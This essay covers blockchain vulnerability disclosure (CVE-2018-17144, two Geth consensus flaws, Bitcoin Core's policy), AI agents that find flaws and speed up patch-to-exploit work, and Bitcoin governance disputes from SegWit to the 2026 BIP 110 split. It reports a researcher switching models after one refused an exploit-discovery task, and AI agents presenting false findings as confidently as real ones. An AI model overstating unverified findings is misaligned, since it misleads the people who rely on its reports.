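The email reported only the crash. People later disputed whether awemany knew more. *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (sickpig, 2018), written by one of the recipients, pointed to a note that awemany had timestamped before sending the email. The note warned of "creating money out of thin air". In the email, awemany wrote that the crash seemed to prevent this. By 17:47 Matt Corallo, a Core developer, had worked out that the crash didn't prevent it in newer versions.

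Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives a timeline of what followed. At 19:15 Corallo began trying to reach the head of Slush Pool, one of the mining pools that had helped end the 2013 split. At 19:29 Gregory Maxwell timestamped a digital fingerprint of a test that created coins. This kept the test secret but would later prove that the developers had it that evening. At 20:30 Corallo got through to Slush Pool, handed over the patch and described only the crash. The pool was running the patch 18 minutes later.

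The developers published the patch at 21:57, seven hours after the email, and sent an advisory to a group of Bitcoin businesses ten minutes later. Slush Pool had already been safe for more than an hour when outsiders were first able to study the new code. But most people don't compile their own software, and the ready-made version, 0.16.3, didn't come out until 20:44 the next day.

All of these messages mentioned the crash and left out the creation of coins. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Details* explains that a crash was serious enough to make people upgrade and would not tip off an attacker to the more damaging use of the flaw. Unlike a silent patch, this approach gave node owners a true and sufficient reason to hurry. But a single code change fixed both problems, so anyone who studied it closely could find the coin-creation problem.

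Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144* recounts that several developers worked out the coin-creation flaw for themselves. On 20 September somebody posted its full impact on a public forum and quickly took the post down, but the claim kept circulating. At 19:50 that evening, Bitcoin Core's security address received a report from David Jaenson, who had discovered the flaw independently. Bitcoin Core's developers published the full details the same day. They had kept the flaw secret for just under three days after releasing the patch, and believed that more than half of Bitcoin's mining power had upgraded in that time.

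### What upgraded miners can do for old nodes

The patch was a soft fork, so the developers did not need to reach every node. Once most mining power was running the patch, a block containing counterfeit coins would soon have been on the shorter branch, and its miner would have lost a reward worth about $80,000. Before the miners upgraded, an attacker could have hoped that others would build on the bad block.

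This mattered because most node owners upgrade slowly. Ren Crypto Fish and colleagues estimate that the median time to upgrade is 40 weeks. At that rate, half of the nodes would still have been vulnerable in late June 2019, nine months after the patch, although the urgent warnings probably got people to upgrade faster. Bitcoin Optech reports that an overwhelming majority of nodes eventually moved to safe versions.

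Bitcoin Magazine went further and predicted that if someone mined a bad block, old nodes would accept it at first and then switch to the valid chain once it was longer. After the full disclosure, someone exploited the flaw on Bitcoin's test network, where developers can try things out with worthless coins. Nodes on the 0.14 versions crashed. Nodes on versions 0.15.0 to 0.16.2 accepted the bad block and failed to switch to a longer valid chain when one appeared, because they could not undo the spending of a coin that had been spent twice. They stayed stuck until their owners repaired them by hand.

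So upgraded miners protected the chain, and they protected old nodes as long as nobody mined a bad block. If somebody had, the old nodes would have dropped out, but their owners would not necessarily have lost money. Few miners would have built on the bad block, so a merchant who waited for many more blocks before accepting a payment would have noticed that they weren't coming. Bitcoin Optech (2018) advised people who did not plan to upgrade to wait for 30 blocks.

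Bitcoin's developers had used a soft fork for a secret repair before. In a reply to karalabe, Maxwell described a flaw in how nodes read digital signatures, which could have split Windows and 32-bit machines from all the others. The developers first released software that would not pass on or mine any signature in an unusual format. They then proposed BIP 66, a rule that banned those formats altogether. Miners signalled for it without knowing its most urgent purpose, and its activation in July 2015 exposed the miners who skipped their checks. The developers revealed the flaw only after the rule had removed the danger, even for outdated nodes.

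Maxwell asked why Ethereum's developers didn't do the same. Vitalik Buterin answered that they often can't. An Ethereum transaction can run a program whose behaviour depends on everything that happened before it, so a miner can't tell whether it will trigger a flaw without running it. A miner who ran it and then discarded it would have wasted the computation, and an attacker could flood miners with such transactions. Buterin thought this was partly good, because it also makes it hard for miners to censor a particular application.

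Another developer, Daira, who worked on the currency Zcash, separately objected that when one of several clients is wrong, making the rest compatible with its mistake would force users of the correct clients to upgrade too.

### Two flaws in one Geth function

Geth's developers dealt with two such mistakes within 13 months. Both concerned a built-in function that copies data from one place in memory to another, and both arose because Geth avoided making a separate copy of the data. The developers patched the first silently and announced the fix for the second in advance.

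The 2020 flaw occurred when a program on Ethereum wrote X into memory, called the built-in function to return it, overwrote the memory with Y, and then read what the function had returned. The correct result was X, but Geth gave Y because it kept the returned data in the same memory that the program had overwritten. A node that gets a different result from the rest of the network rejects the network's blocks as invalid. Upgraded miners could not help the owner of such a node, because the old software would reject the valid chain however long it grew.

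John Youngseok Yang, a researcher, reported the flaw on 15 July 2020. Geth's developers released the fix five days later in version 1.9.17 without mentioning it. On 11 November, 114 days after the release, a transaction triggered the flaw and split old Geth nodes from the network. CoinDesk reported that a representative of Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, said its team had triggered the flaw on purpose, although headlines described the split as accidental. The team was running a test, and nobody alleged malice.

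The side chain lasted only about 30 blocks, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020), but it caused trouble because of the services on it. Infura, which runs nodes for other businesses, was still using an old version. When Infura failed, the wallet MetaMask also had problems, and the exchange Binance halted withdrawals. Blockchair, which runs a website for looking up transactions, had seen the July release but judged it a minor change and decided that upgrading wasn't worth the downtime.

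Guido Vranken, a security researcher, reported the second flaw on 17 August 2021, while the Geth team was meeting in Berlin. The flaw appeared when a program copied data to a location that overlapped the original. In an example from Geth's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021), a function should have returned 0, 1, 2, 3 but returned 0, 0, 1, 2.

This time the team announced on 18 August that a security release would follow six days later. It thought this was safe because the fix looked generic, and an attacker would have to work out which function was at fault, which data it corrupted and what special circumstances the attack required. The developers also hid the fix in an unrelated change that made Geth faster. They planned to publish the details after four to eight weeks.

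Someone exploited the flaw on 27 August, three days after the release, from an account funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from. The same person had exploited the flaw twelve minutes earlier on a chain that runs copied Geth code. Most Ethereum miners had already upgraded and stayed on the correct chain, but Flexpool, BTC.com and Binance had not upgraded, CoinDesk (2021) reported. Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation identified miners on the wrong chain from labels in their blocks, and within about four hours BTC.com had upgraded and Binance was upgrading.

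### How much the Geth incidents reveal about secrecy

Geth's developers later called announcing the 2021 fix dangerous and thought they were unlikely to do it again. But after the 2020 split, Szilágyi still defended keeping that flaw secret. He argued that it had gone unnoticed for more than a year, so the chance of someone finding it was tiny, while pointing it out would have invited an attack. Most nodes had upgraded by November and were unharmed.

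The dates are only weak evidence for his view. The 114 days don't measure how long an attacker would have needed, because no attacker is known to have looked. The three days in 2021 don't prove that the announcement caused the attack, since the altered code was public either way. The Ethereum Foundation had also published an account of the 2020 incident, which involved a very similar mistake in the same function, and that account may have helped the attacker.

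The known incidents are also a biased sample. Szilágyi wrote that his team had fixed a number of flaws of this kind over the years without publishing them. Outsiders never hear of a silent patch that works, so comparing known incidents will make silence look worse than it is. The comparison will also miss failures that have not yet come to light, such as a flaw that someone has found and is saving to exploit later.

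The two cases show fairly clearly that people upgrade faster when they are given a reason. Most miners upgraded within three days in 2021, whereas Infura and Blockchair had not upgraded after 114 days. One commenter on karalabe, posting as dankrad, suggested that the developers could have gained some of this benefit without revealing the flaw by marking a later release as critical, without saying why, a week or two after the silent patch. He also thought it inconsistent to tell people that old versions are fine and then rely on them to install secret fixes.

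Others wanted the developers to warn the largest operators privately. James Prestwich, founder of the company Summa, thought the Geth team had a duty to notify dependent projects. On a developers' call two days after the 2020 split, Szilágyi and Micah Zoltu, another Ethereum developer, opposed a private notification list, according to CoinDesk's *Developers Debate Disclosure Protocols After ‘Accidental’ Ethereum Hard Fork* (2020). Zoltu objected that it would favour some businesses over others. Szilágyi worried that each additional person who knew of a flaw might leak it, though he conceded that the team should have told users that an old version was vulnerable.

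Their concerns are reasonable, but the 2020 split suggests that telling nobody harmed the customers of a single company, Infura. Bitcoin's developers had taken the risk of telling Slush Pool about a flaw in 2018, and limited it by describing only the crash. The Block's *Ethereum's consensus bug chain split revives the specter of network centralization* (2020) reports that Infura promised to follow new releases more closely and to run other clients alongside Geth.

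Daira described how Zcash avoids much of this dilemma. Each version of its main client shuts itself down about 16 weeks after release. Everyone knows this and plans for it, and the developers know exactly when the last copy with a given flaw will stop running. If Geth had followed the same rule, every vulnerable version would have stopped by 9 November 2020, two days before Optimism's test. But it would have been a considerable imposition on owners to accept that their nodes could stop on a fixed date. The rule also depends on the program enforcing its own expiry date. An AI model's weights are only data, and anyone can load them with a program that doesn't expire.

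### From case-by-case decisions to a policy

For years, Bitcoin Core's developers often fixed flaws without ever disclosing them. In July 2024, Antoine Poinsot announced a policy to change this and admitted that the project had done "a poor job" of disclosure, as Bitcoin News reported. He hoped that contributors who knew about old flaws would be better at avoiding new ones. The developers began by disclosing flaws they had fixed in version 0.21.0 or earlier, some as early as 2015.

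Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories* sets out the rules, which depend on how severe a flaw is:

| Severity | Example | When the details come out |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A crash that is extremely difficult to cause | 2 weeks after a major release with the fix |
| Medium | An attacker can delay a node's receipt of new blocks | 2 weeks after support ends for the last affected version, about a year after the fix |
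| High | A remote crash that could take many nodes offline | The same as for medium |
| Critical | The creation of coins in CVE-2018-17144 | No fixed rule |

Two weeks before publishing details, the developers announce how many flaws they will reveal and how severe they are. The one-year delay is a little longer than the 40 weeks that the median node takes to upgrade, so most nodes should be safe before attackers can read the details. Operators who still haven't upgraded mainly endanger themselves. An AI developer could not rely on the same delay, because someone could keep an old copy of a model for the dangerous help it gives and use the published details on it ten years later.

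The policy leaves out critical flaws, where secrecy matters most. The developers expect to improvise for these, as they did in 2018. That is probably sensible, because the right response depends on details such as whether a soft fork can protect old nodes and whether developers can give a less serious symptom as the public reason to upgrade.

Ethereum's client teams now tend to announce that a release fixes security flaws but withhold the explanation. In February 2026, the Geth team labeled a release a security hot-fix and identified the two flaws it fixed only by catalogue number. The team also recommended that owners replace the key that identifies their node to others, which hinted at where one of the flaws might be.

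Besu's developers followed a similar course that summer. CertiK, a security company, privately reported five flaws to them, with working demonstrations. Each flaw could slow down or crash a node, and on an open network any computer that connected to the node could exploit it. The developers released the fixes on 27 July in version 26.7.1, which they openly labelled a security release and strongly recommended installing without delay (Faridi, 2026, *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*). The technical details followed on 14 August.

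Besu's users therefore had 18 days in which they knew they should upgrade, while attackers had the patched code but no official description of the flaws. How much those 18 days helped users depends on how long it takes to develop a working attack from the code, and AI has changed how long that takes.

### AI agents that look for flaws

The Ethereum Foundation's security team has been running groups of AI agents on the software Ethereum depends on. One flaw they found, CVE-2026-34219, was in a library that voting clients use to pass messages to each other. A node can tell another how long to wait before reconnecting, and the library accepted waiting times close to the largest it could represent. When it later added a small margin to the stored time, the result exceeded that limit and the library crashed, as VulDB's *CVE-2026-34219 in libp2p-gossipsub* (2026) explains. Bitcoin's 2010 emergency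 began with the same kind of error.

According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a real validator bug*, any connected computer could send the message, which could take a validator offline until its owner restarted it. The library's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.49.4, and the catalogue entry for the flaw appeared on 31 March 2026.

*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the team works. Some agents turn a piece of code into precise guesses about how it might fail. Others take one guess each and try to build a demonstration. Separate agents recheck the results and remove duplicates, and a person makes the final decision. A guess counts as a finding only if someone who didn't write the demonstration can run it against the real code.

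Most guesses fail this test or turn out to be duplicates or irrelevant. A typical false alarm is a crash that occurs only in a version of the program built for debugging, or one that depends on an internal value no outsider could produce. The agents write up these cases as confidently as the real ones. Baxevanis found that most of the work went into judging which flaws were real, and surprisingly little into finding them. Agents also did poorly on flaws in which every step was valid and only the order was wrong. The 2020 Geth flaw, which involved a sequence of write, copy, overwrite and read, looks like one of these.

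Human developers have to do much of this judging, and the number of reports is growing. Kanchan Kaur of Consensys, the company behind Besu and the voting client Teku, wrote that the Teku team handles about 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and that the number has climbed sharply as AI has improved (EconoTimes, *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients*, 2026). The trend extends well beyond blockchains. In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports that the number of flaws added to the public catalogue each month doubled in 2026, and that half of those that AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

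The flood of reports weakens secrecy even before a patch exists. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, people who sort reports for a living have noticed that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. A researcher named Anand asks how many others have found the same flaw and kept quiet. On the security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), a contributor suggested assuming that anyone can find whatever an AI model has found, and giving up on embargoes, agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date. The maintainers of Linux and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to be moving toward this approach.

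### The time between a patch and an attack

After the patch comes out, an attacker has an easier job than the agents at the Ethereum Foundation. From the patch, the attacker knows that there is a real flaw and roughly where it is. The attacker can also run each attempted attack against the old and new versions, and a different result is a good sign that the attack works. The attacker can therefore skip most of the sorting that takes up the defenders' time.

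Anand tested this on React, a widely used tool for building websites. He downloaded the changes in a set of security patches and, with the help of a language model, had a working attack in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days. Willison (2026) reports a similar case from August 2026. About ten minutes after a fix became public, the website of Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist, began to receive probes for the flaw, apparently from automated programs that watch for code changes.

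Madhavapeddy then found that his own agents could discover the flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. One model refused the task, so he switched to another. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that a rumour now seems to give attackers enough information to find a flaw. If so, advance notices like Geth's in 2021 have become more dangerous, at least when they name the affected part of the software. Geth's did not, but an AI agent can search the whole program much more easily than a person could in 2021.

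Linux developers had a practice very similar to the silent patch. They fixed a flaw in public code and told only a closed group why the fix mattered. In May 2026 this failed when an outsider noticed one of the fixes, understood its purpose and published the flaw. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, notes that other people had spotted the change earlier.

These examples come from web software and an operating system, and blockchain clients may be harder to attack. A miner who wanted to exploit the 2018 Bitcoin flaw still had to produce a block and risk losing the reward. In the longer run, defenders who search first may also leave less for attackers to find. Baxevanis reports that when the agents search mature, heavily audited code, almost nothing they find survives the checks. But in 2021 someone worked out the flaw behind a disguised fix to Geth within three days, and the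 same job would probably take no longer now.

Developers can do little to lengthen this interval once the code is public, so the most useful work has to happen before then. If they gave a patch like the one from 2018 to today's three largest pools, most of the mining power would be safe before any outsider saw the code. But each call would raise the risk of a leak, and Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that even a vague leak could be enough to expose the flaw. Telling the pools first also wouldn't help with flaws like Besu's, where every node owner has to install the fix and one who waits until the next morning may be too late.

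## Disputed rule changes: the block size war and the 2026 split

Between 2015 and 2017, Bitcoin's users, miners and companies fought over the 1-megabyte cap on blocks. They could not agree on whether the cap was a flaw, whereas nobody argued for keeping the flaw that let miners counterfeit coins. A separate repair went unused until late in the dispute, though few of them objected to the repair itself.

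### Cheap payments or cheap checking

With one 1-megabyte block about every ten minutes, Bitcoin could process only a few transactions a second. When demand exceeded that, users bid against each other with fees. The "big blockers" wanted to raise the cap with a hard fork because they feared that high fees would end Bitcoin's use as everyday cash. The "small blockers" wanted to keep nodes cheap to run. They argued that if blocks became too large for home computers to process, only data centres could check the rules and everyone else would have to trust them.

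Jonathan Bier wrote *The Blocksize War* from the small-block side, and Roger Ver, an early investor in Bitcoin companies, wrote *Hijacking Bitcoin* with Steve Patterson from the big-block side. Buterin, who favoured moderately bigger blocks at the time, compares the two books in *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war*. Both books accept that there is a trade-off between keeping payments cheap and keeping the blockchain easy to check, but they disagree about who was seizing control. Bier says users were defending Bitcoin against a few miners and exchanges that wanted to settle its rules among themselves. Ver says a small circle of developers turned Bitcoin from digital cash into digital gold without asking anyone. He also says the company Blockstream stood to profit by building the payment systems Bitcoin would need if its blocks stayed small.

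Compromise was possible. Buterin's idea was that if demand rose a hundredfold, blocks would grow tenfold and fees would rise tenfold. Adam Back of Blockstream suggested raising the limit to 2, then 4, then 8 megabytes. Buterin mostly blames the big blockers for the failure of such plans, because they soon went from asking for a specific larger limit to rejecting almost any limit.

The fix caught up in this dispute was for transaction malleability. Every Bitcoin transaction has an identifier calculated from its contents, and the calculation used to include the signatures. While a transaction was on its way to a miner, a stranger could rewrite a signature in a different but equally valid form. The payment still went through, but under a new identifier, so a business looking for the old one might think the payment had failed and pay again. Malleability also made it risky to sign a transaction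 that spent coins from another transaction not yet in a block. The Lightning Network, a system for making small payments outside the blockchain, depends on signing such transactions.

Segregated Witness, or SegWit, fixed this by moving signatures into a separate part of the block that doesn't affect the identifier. Old nodes don't receive that part, so their 1-megabyte cap doesn't apply to it, and a block can hold up to about twice as many ordinary transactions. SegWit therefore both fixed the bug and modestly increased capacity, and it needed only a soft fork. Buterin thought it was far more complicated than simply raising the cap. Many big blockers also saw it as a substitute for the increase they wanted, which gave them a reason to resist the bug fix too. An AI developer who puts a safety fix in the same update as an unpopular change to the model's behaviour risks the same resistance.

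### Three clients with bigger blocks

In August 2015 Mike Hearn and Gavin Andresen, long-standing Bitcoin developers, released Bitcoin XT, a code fork of Bitcoin Core. If 75% of the last 1,000 blocks signalled support, XT would raise the block size cap to 8 megabytes and then double it every two years until it reached about 8 gigabytes. Several large mining pools wanted 8 megabytes but not the doublings, and did not want to abandon Core's developers. Attackers flooded XT nodes with traffic, and moderators on the main Bitcoin forums deleted posts that promoted it. One moderator, known as Theymos, wrote that if 90% of the forum's users found this intolerable, he wanted them to leave. Bier concedes that big blockers had a real grievance here. XT never came close to the 75% threshold.

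Bitcoin Classic, released early in 2016, would have raised the block size limit to only 2 megabytes, again with 75% support. At a meeting in Hong Kong that February, a group of miners promised to keep running software compatible with Core, and several Core contributors promised to write a hard fork that could follow SegWit. The agreement deprived Classic of the miners it needed. But the contributors could speak only for themselves, Bitcoin Core never adopted a hard fork, and each side accused the other of breaking its word.

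Bitcoin Unlimited dropped the fixed cap on block size. Each miner would choose how large a block to make and how large a block to accept, in the hope that their choices would converge. Its supporters called this a market, but Buterin thought that was an extreme stretch of the word. More than a third of blocks signalled for Unlimited in the spring of 2017, but its software was unreliable. In January, Ver's pool mined a block slightly over the existing limit, which other nodes rejected, and in March attackers used a flaw to crash a large share of the nodes running Unlimited.

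Buterin thinks it was a worse mistake that the big-block clients long lacked "wipeout protection". Without it, big-block nodes would switch back to the old chain if it ever overtook theirs, which was a risk for anyone buying coins on the new chain. Clients can prevent this by requiring the first new block to be invalid under the old rules. Buterin found it hard to believe that the clients' developers did not see how much this protection mattered.

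He thinks the big blockers were right that blocks needed to grow, but lost partly because they were worse at building software. Skilled developers preferred to work with other skilled developers, and nearly all of them were on Bitcoin Core. The opposition therefore got little practice and kept making errors that drove supporters away. He calls this a one-sided competence trap. His account also suggests that mining support made Unlimited's chances look better than they were, because a miner could signal for the software without trusting it to run a business.

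In March 2017 a group of exchanges announced that if Unlimited split the chain, they would list its coin separately, and only if it protected customers from replay attacks. In a replay attack, a payment signed for one chain may be copied onto the other, so the sender loses coins on both. Exchange officials told CoinDesk (2017) that they did not intend to act as decision-makers. Jesse Powell, who ran the exchange Kraken, added that nobody had committed to leaving the BTC ticker with Core's chain, and that some exchanges would give it to the longest chain.

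### The 95% veto

Bitcoin Core released SegWit in October 2016. It would take effect if 95% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period, about two weeks, signalled support for it. That required 1,916 blocks, so a single pool with just over 5% of the mining power could stop it by mining 101 blocks without the signal.

The developers set the threshold at 95% of miners for safety, because when that many enforce a soft fork, few remain who might extend an invalid block by mistake. They meant the signal to show that a miner had installed the software, but many miners treated it as a vote, and some withheld it to bargain for bigger blocks. Signalling stayed at around 30% for months.

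At least one company may have had a private motive. In April 2017 Gregory Maxwell reported that SegWit would disable a covert form of ASICBoost, a shortcut that lets mining machines do less work per attempt. Bitmain, which made most of the world's mining machines and owned AntPool, acknowledged that its chips supported ASICBoost but denied using the covert form on Bitcoin's main network. Nobody has shown that ASICBoost decided Bitmain's position on SegWit, but under a 95% rule a large pool could delay a repair for everyone without giving its reasons.

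### How SegWit got through

In March 2017 a developer using the name Shaolin Fry proposed BIP 148 to take the decision away from miners. (A BIP, or Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, is a numbered document describing a change.) BIP 148 was a user-activated soft fork, a rule change that nodes enforce from a set date whether or not miners agree. From 1 August, nodes running it would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. According to HackerNoon, miners who ignored these nodes would risk wasting electricity on blocks that the network might later discard.

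As with any soft fork, that would happen if BIP 148's chain started out behind and later overtook theirs. Miners on the BIP 148 side did not face this danger, because nodes enforcing the rule would never switch away. But those miners might be stuck on a slow chain whose coins nobody wanted. Bitcoin Core did not include BIP 148, and most node owners never installed it.

Meanwhile, 58 companies, including pools with more than 80% of mining power, tried to settle the dispute with the New York Agreement of 23 May 2017. They agreed to activate SegWit at an 80% threshold and to raise the cap to 2 megabytes with a hard fork within six months. Small blockers saw this as a corporate takeover. Buterin defends the agreement by arguing that small blockers had demanded consensus among users while refusing to define who the users were or how to count them. Big blockers had offered mining power, company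 statements and social media discussion as measures, and small blockers had rejected all three, so in his view signatures from major businesses were the only practical way left to show broad support.

The 95% threshold was written into software already running on thousands of computers, so an agreement in New York could not change it. James Hilliard, an engineer, worked around it with BIP 91. Once 269 out of 336 blocks (80%, over a little more than two days) had signalled for BIP 91, the miners running it would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. The other 20% would then have to signal for SegWit or lose their rewards. This would raise signalling to nearly 100% and meet the original threshold without new software on existing SegWit nodes.

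Eliosoff (2017) worked through the timetables in *The BIP148 chain split may be inevitable* on 9 June and thought it extremely unlikely that this kind of scheme could activate SegWit in time to avoid a split. But the miners moved faster than he expected, and BIP 91 came into force on 23 July, nine days before the BIP 148 deadline. By 1 August the miners were signalling for SegWit, so nodes enforcing BIP 148 had no blocks to reject. SegWit took effect on 24 August, ten months after its release, and protected people who used the new transaction format from malleability.

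### Bitcoin Cash and the cancelled hard fork

Some big blockers did not want SegWit at all. On 1 August they split off Bitcoin Cash, with a cap of 8 megabytes. This time they had prepared properly, by requiring the first block to exceed 1 megabyte, which prevented a wipeout, and by making payments on one chain invalid on the other. They also added an emergency rule that made the mining puzzle 20% easier whenever six blocks took more than 12 hours. The first block still took about six hours to appear. The chain survived, but miners soon learned to leave until the puzzle became easy and then return to mine a burst of blocks, so the developers replaced the rule that November.

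Bitcoin Cash settled the block size argument only briefly for the people who joined it. Its developers dropped the idea of letting miners set any block size they liked and adopted a cap of 32 megabytes. The community has since split twice more.

The second half of the New York Agreement, a hard fork to 2 megabytes known as SegWit2x, was still due in mid-November. Jeff Garzik, who had raised the alarm in 2010, led work on the client. Miners with most of the computing power still declared their support, but Core's developers opposed the fork and several companies dropped out. Traders on the exchange Bitfinex could already buy and sell each side's future coins, and they priced SegWit2x's coin at a small fraction of the one that would keep the existing rules. On 8 November, Garzik and five other leading supporters called off the fork, writing that they had not built enough consensus.

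### Who decided in 2017

Small blockers generally credit users who ran their own nodes with getting SegWit activated. Miner support had stayed at about 30% for most of a year, users set a deadline through BIP 148, and the miners gave way days before it. Bier's history, which describes users beating a coalition of miners and companies, fits this view. But the New York Agreement had already committed most miners to SegWit, on a timetable that pointed to late July. BIP 148 may have made them keep that commitment or act sooner, or it may have had little effect.

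Ver argues that miners govern Bitcoin. SegWit stalled until miners acted through BIP 91, then activated within weeks, which supports his view. But SegWit2x failed even though miners with most of the mining power had declared support for it. Buterin endorses Bier's objection that people who wanted miners in charge would quickly change their minds if miners voted themselves larger rewards.

A third explanation is that exchanges and investors decided the outcome. Miners need a coin that sells, and futures prices indicated which one would. After Bitcoin Cash split off, miners moved back and forth between the chains as the profits changed, as this explanation predicts. But many large companies had backed SegWit2x by signing the New York Agreement, and it still failed, so the people who hold and trade coins seem to have had more influence than the managers of the businesses that serve them.

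SegWit's adoption doesn't show whether node owners, miners or investors control rule changes, because by August 2017 all three groups mostly accepted it. SegWit2x is more useful because miners and large companies backed it, while most nodes ran Core and futures traders bet against it. Its failure is evidence against control by miners, but doesn't show whether nodes or investors stopped it. Records from inside the mining pools would help, especially if they showed what price the operators expected in July for BIP 148 coins. The clearest evidence would come from a case in which many node owners enforced a rule that both miners and investors rejected, as happened in Bitcoin in 2026.

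### Taproot's short trial

Before that, Taproot had gone more smoothly. This soft fork, which makes complex payments smaller and more private, had almost no opponents, but developers still spent months in early 2021 arguing over how to activate it, especially whether nodes should enforce it on a fixed date if miners held back. Luke Dashjr, who had worked out during the 2013 split which chain the miners should return to, wanted a fixed date. The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled* reports that another developer, Antoine Poinsot, later complained that Dashjr had stalled activation settings he disagreed with when he was the only maintainer of the collection of BIPs.

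Most developers settled on a procedure called Speedy Trial. Miners had about three months to signal support in 90% of the blocks in one 2,016-block period. If they failed, the attempt would lapse and developers could reconsider. Preventing activation in a period took 202 blocks that didn't signal support, instead of the 101 needed under a 95% threshold, but a refusal would be clear within weeks. Miners reached the threshold in June, and the rules took effect in November, which gave node owners five months to upgrade. Speedy Trial worked well for a change that hardly anyone opposed, but it didn't settle what to do when miners refuse a change that many users want.

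### BIP 110: a deadline with few miners behind it

The 2026 dispute was about storing images and other files in Bitcoin transactions, which people had been doing since late 2022. In 2025 Bitcoin Core 30 raised its default limit on one field used for this from about 83 bytes to 100,000. The limit controls which unconfirmed transactions a node passes on, so raising it did not change the consensus rules. Opponents gathered around Bitcoin Knots, the code fork of Core that Dashjr maintains.

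*Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025), better known as BIP 110, proposed a ban of about a year on most pieces of data longer than 256 bytes and on several transaction features that people used to store files. Ohm, building on a draft by Dashjr, argued that someone who stores a picture pays one miner once, while every node owner has to keep it and pass it on without being paid. This argument repeated the small blockers' concern about the cost of running a node and added moral disapproval of the content.

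Lopp, in *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, replied that nodes mostly skip over such data, so it takes less computation to check than ordinary payments, and that the cap on block size already limits the total amount. The ban was also easy to evade. Within three hours of the first draft, Peter Todd had put the draft's entire text into a transaction that complied with the ban. Ohm accepted that determined people would evade it by splitting files, but wanted to raise their costs and signal that they were unwelcome.

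The activation plan had no provision for the proposal to lapse. The rules would take effect early if 55% of blocks (1,109 of 2,016) signalled. Ohm justified the low threshold by saying that the matter was urgent and the rules temporary. If miners didn't reach 55%, nodes running BIP 110 would reject blocks that did not signal from block 961,632 onward, much as BIP 148's nodes would have done.

Supporters told miners that enforcing the rule was the safe choice, because the enforcing chain could wipe out the other chain but could not be wiped out by it. orangesurf (2026) explained why the risk shifts to the enforcing side when few miners enforce the rule. A chain with a small share of mining power is not expected to catch up, so miners on the larger chain face little risk, while nodes that enforce the rule cut themselves off from that chain. Todd reviewed the code and expected the same result.

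Like Unlimited, the software seemed unreliable. According to Lopp, the first test release failed some of its own tests. In June, Bier noticed that the client still let people create addresses whose coins they might be unable to spend under the new rules. Two weeks before the deadline, somebody discovered that the code enforced an eighth rule that was not in the specification.

In the last period before the deadline, 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signalled. All 51 came from Ocean, a small pool where Dashjr was chairman and chief technology officer.

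### How a minority chain stalls

*BIP-110 monitoring stream* (0xB10C, 2026) followed the split live with more than 50 connected nodes. On 8 August, the last block shared by both chains appeared at 19:33 UTC. Three minutes later, a miner found a block 961,632 that did not signal support for BIP 110, and nodes running BIP 110 rejected it. At 20:12, to many people's surprise, those nodes received a different block 961,632 that they accepted, and another block followed at 21:49. By then the main chain had reached block 961,638. One of its blocks came from a miner in Ocean's own pool who was not signalling. Three days later, the main chain was more than 400 blocks ahead, and the BIP 110 chain had added no more blocks.

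Bitcoin resets the difficulty of its mining puzzle every 2,016 blocks so that a block takes about ten minutes on average. Between resets, the difficulty stays fixed no matter how many miners leave. A chain that keeps a fraction *s* of the mining power therefore takes an average of 10/*s* minutes to produce a block and 14/*s* days to complete a full period. With 2.53% of the mining power, each block takes about 6.6 hours, and the first reset comes after about 553 days.

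The real figure was lower, because Ocean's miners could signal for free but had to give up income from the main chain to mine on the minority one. Only a small group called Roughnecks mined the minority chain's first two blocks. Dashjr later wrote in *Draft BIP* that the chain had about 0.15% of total mining power left.

| Share of mining power | One block takes | First reset after |
|---|---|---|
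| 30% (roughly SegWit's signalling in spring 2017) | 33 minutes | 47 days |
| 2.53% (BIP 110's signalling) | 6.6 hours | 553 days |
| 0.15% (Dashjr's estimate after the split) | 4.6 days | 25.6 years |

The first two blocks came much faster than this. Even with 2.53% of the power, a group would find two blocks within 136 minutes only about one time in twenty. The miners may have been lucky or used more power at the start than they could sustain.

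The chain would have needed three difficulty resets, taking about two years, to get back to normal. Each reset can cut the difficulty to no less than a quarter of its previous value, and a chain with 2.53% of the previous hashrate needs it to fall roughly fortyfold. The first reset would come after 553 days, the second after another 138 days at 1.6 hours per block, and the third after 35 more days at 25 minutes per block. The split also came at the worst possible time. Because signalling periods coincide with difficulty periods, the nodes split off at the first block of a new difficulty period, with all 2,016 blocks to go before the first reset.

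Slow blocks drive away the miners who could speed them up, because a miner can't spend newly created coins until 100 blocks have been added. That takes about 17 hours at the normal block rate, 27 days at a 2.53% share, and more than 15 months at 0.15%. Merchants who wait for six blocks before they trust a payment would wait four weeks at the lower share. Such a chain needs miners who will work for a long time without pay, in the hope that the coin will one day be worth something.

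Bitcoin Cash had escaped this problem with an emergency rule that lowered the mining difficulty early. BIP 110 could not have included such a rule without becoming a hard fork, because old nodes reject blocks mined at too low a difficulty. A user-activated soft fork therefore depends on attracting miners quickly. Dashjr's advice worked in 2013 because all nodes accepted the stricter chain, and BIP 110's supporters hoped their fork would succeed for the same reason. In 2013, however, BTC Guild switched to the stricter chain, which gave that chain the majority of mining power.

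### Which chain was Bitcoin?

The day after the split, Jon Atack, a BIP editor, proposed marking BIP 110 as closed. In the thread that followed (Atack, 2026, *BIP 110*), a supporter named Greg Tonoski objected that the rules had activated, that an estimated 18,000 nodes enforced them and that he was still accepting payments. Mark "Murch" Erhardt, another editor, answered that the network had rejected the soft fork and that the only miner on the stalled chain had announced it was stopping. Anthony Towns offered to wait until the chain had gone 18 to 28 days without a block, a pace at which its first difficulty reset would be 100 to 150 years away.

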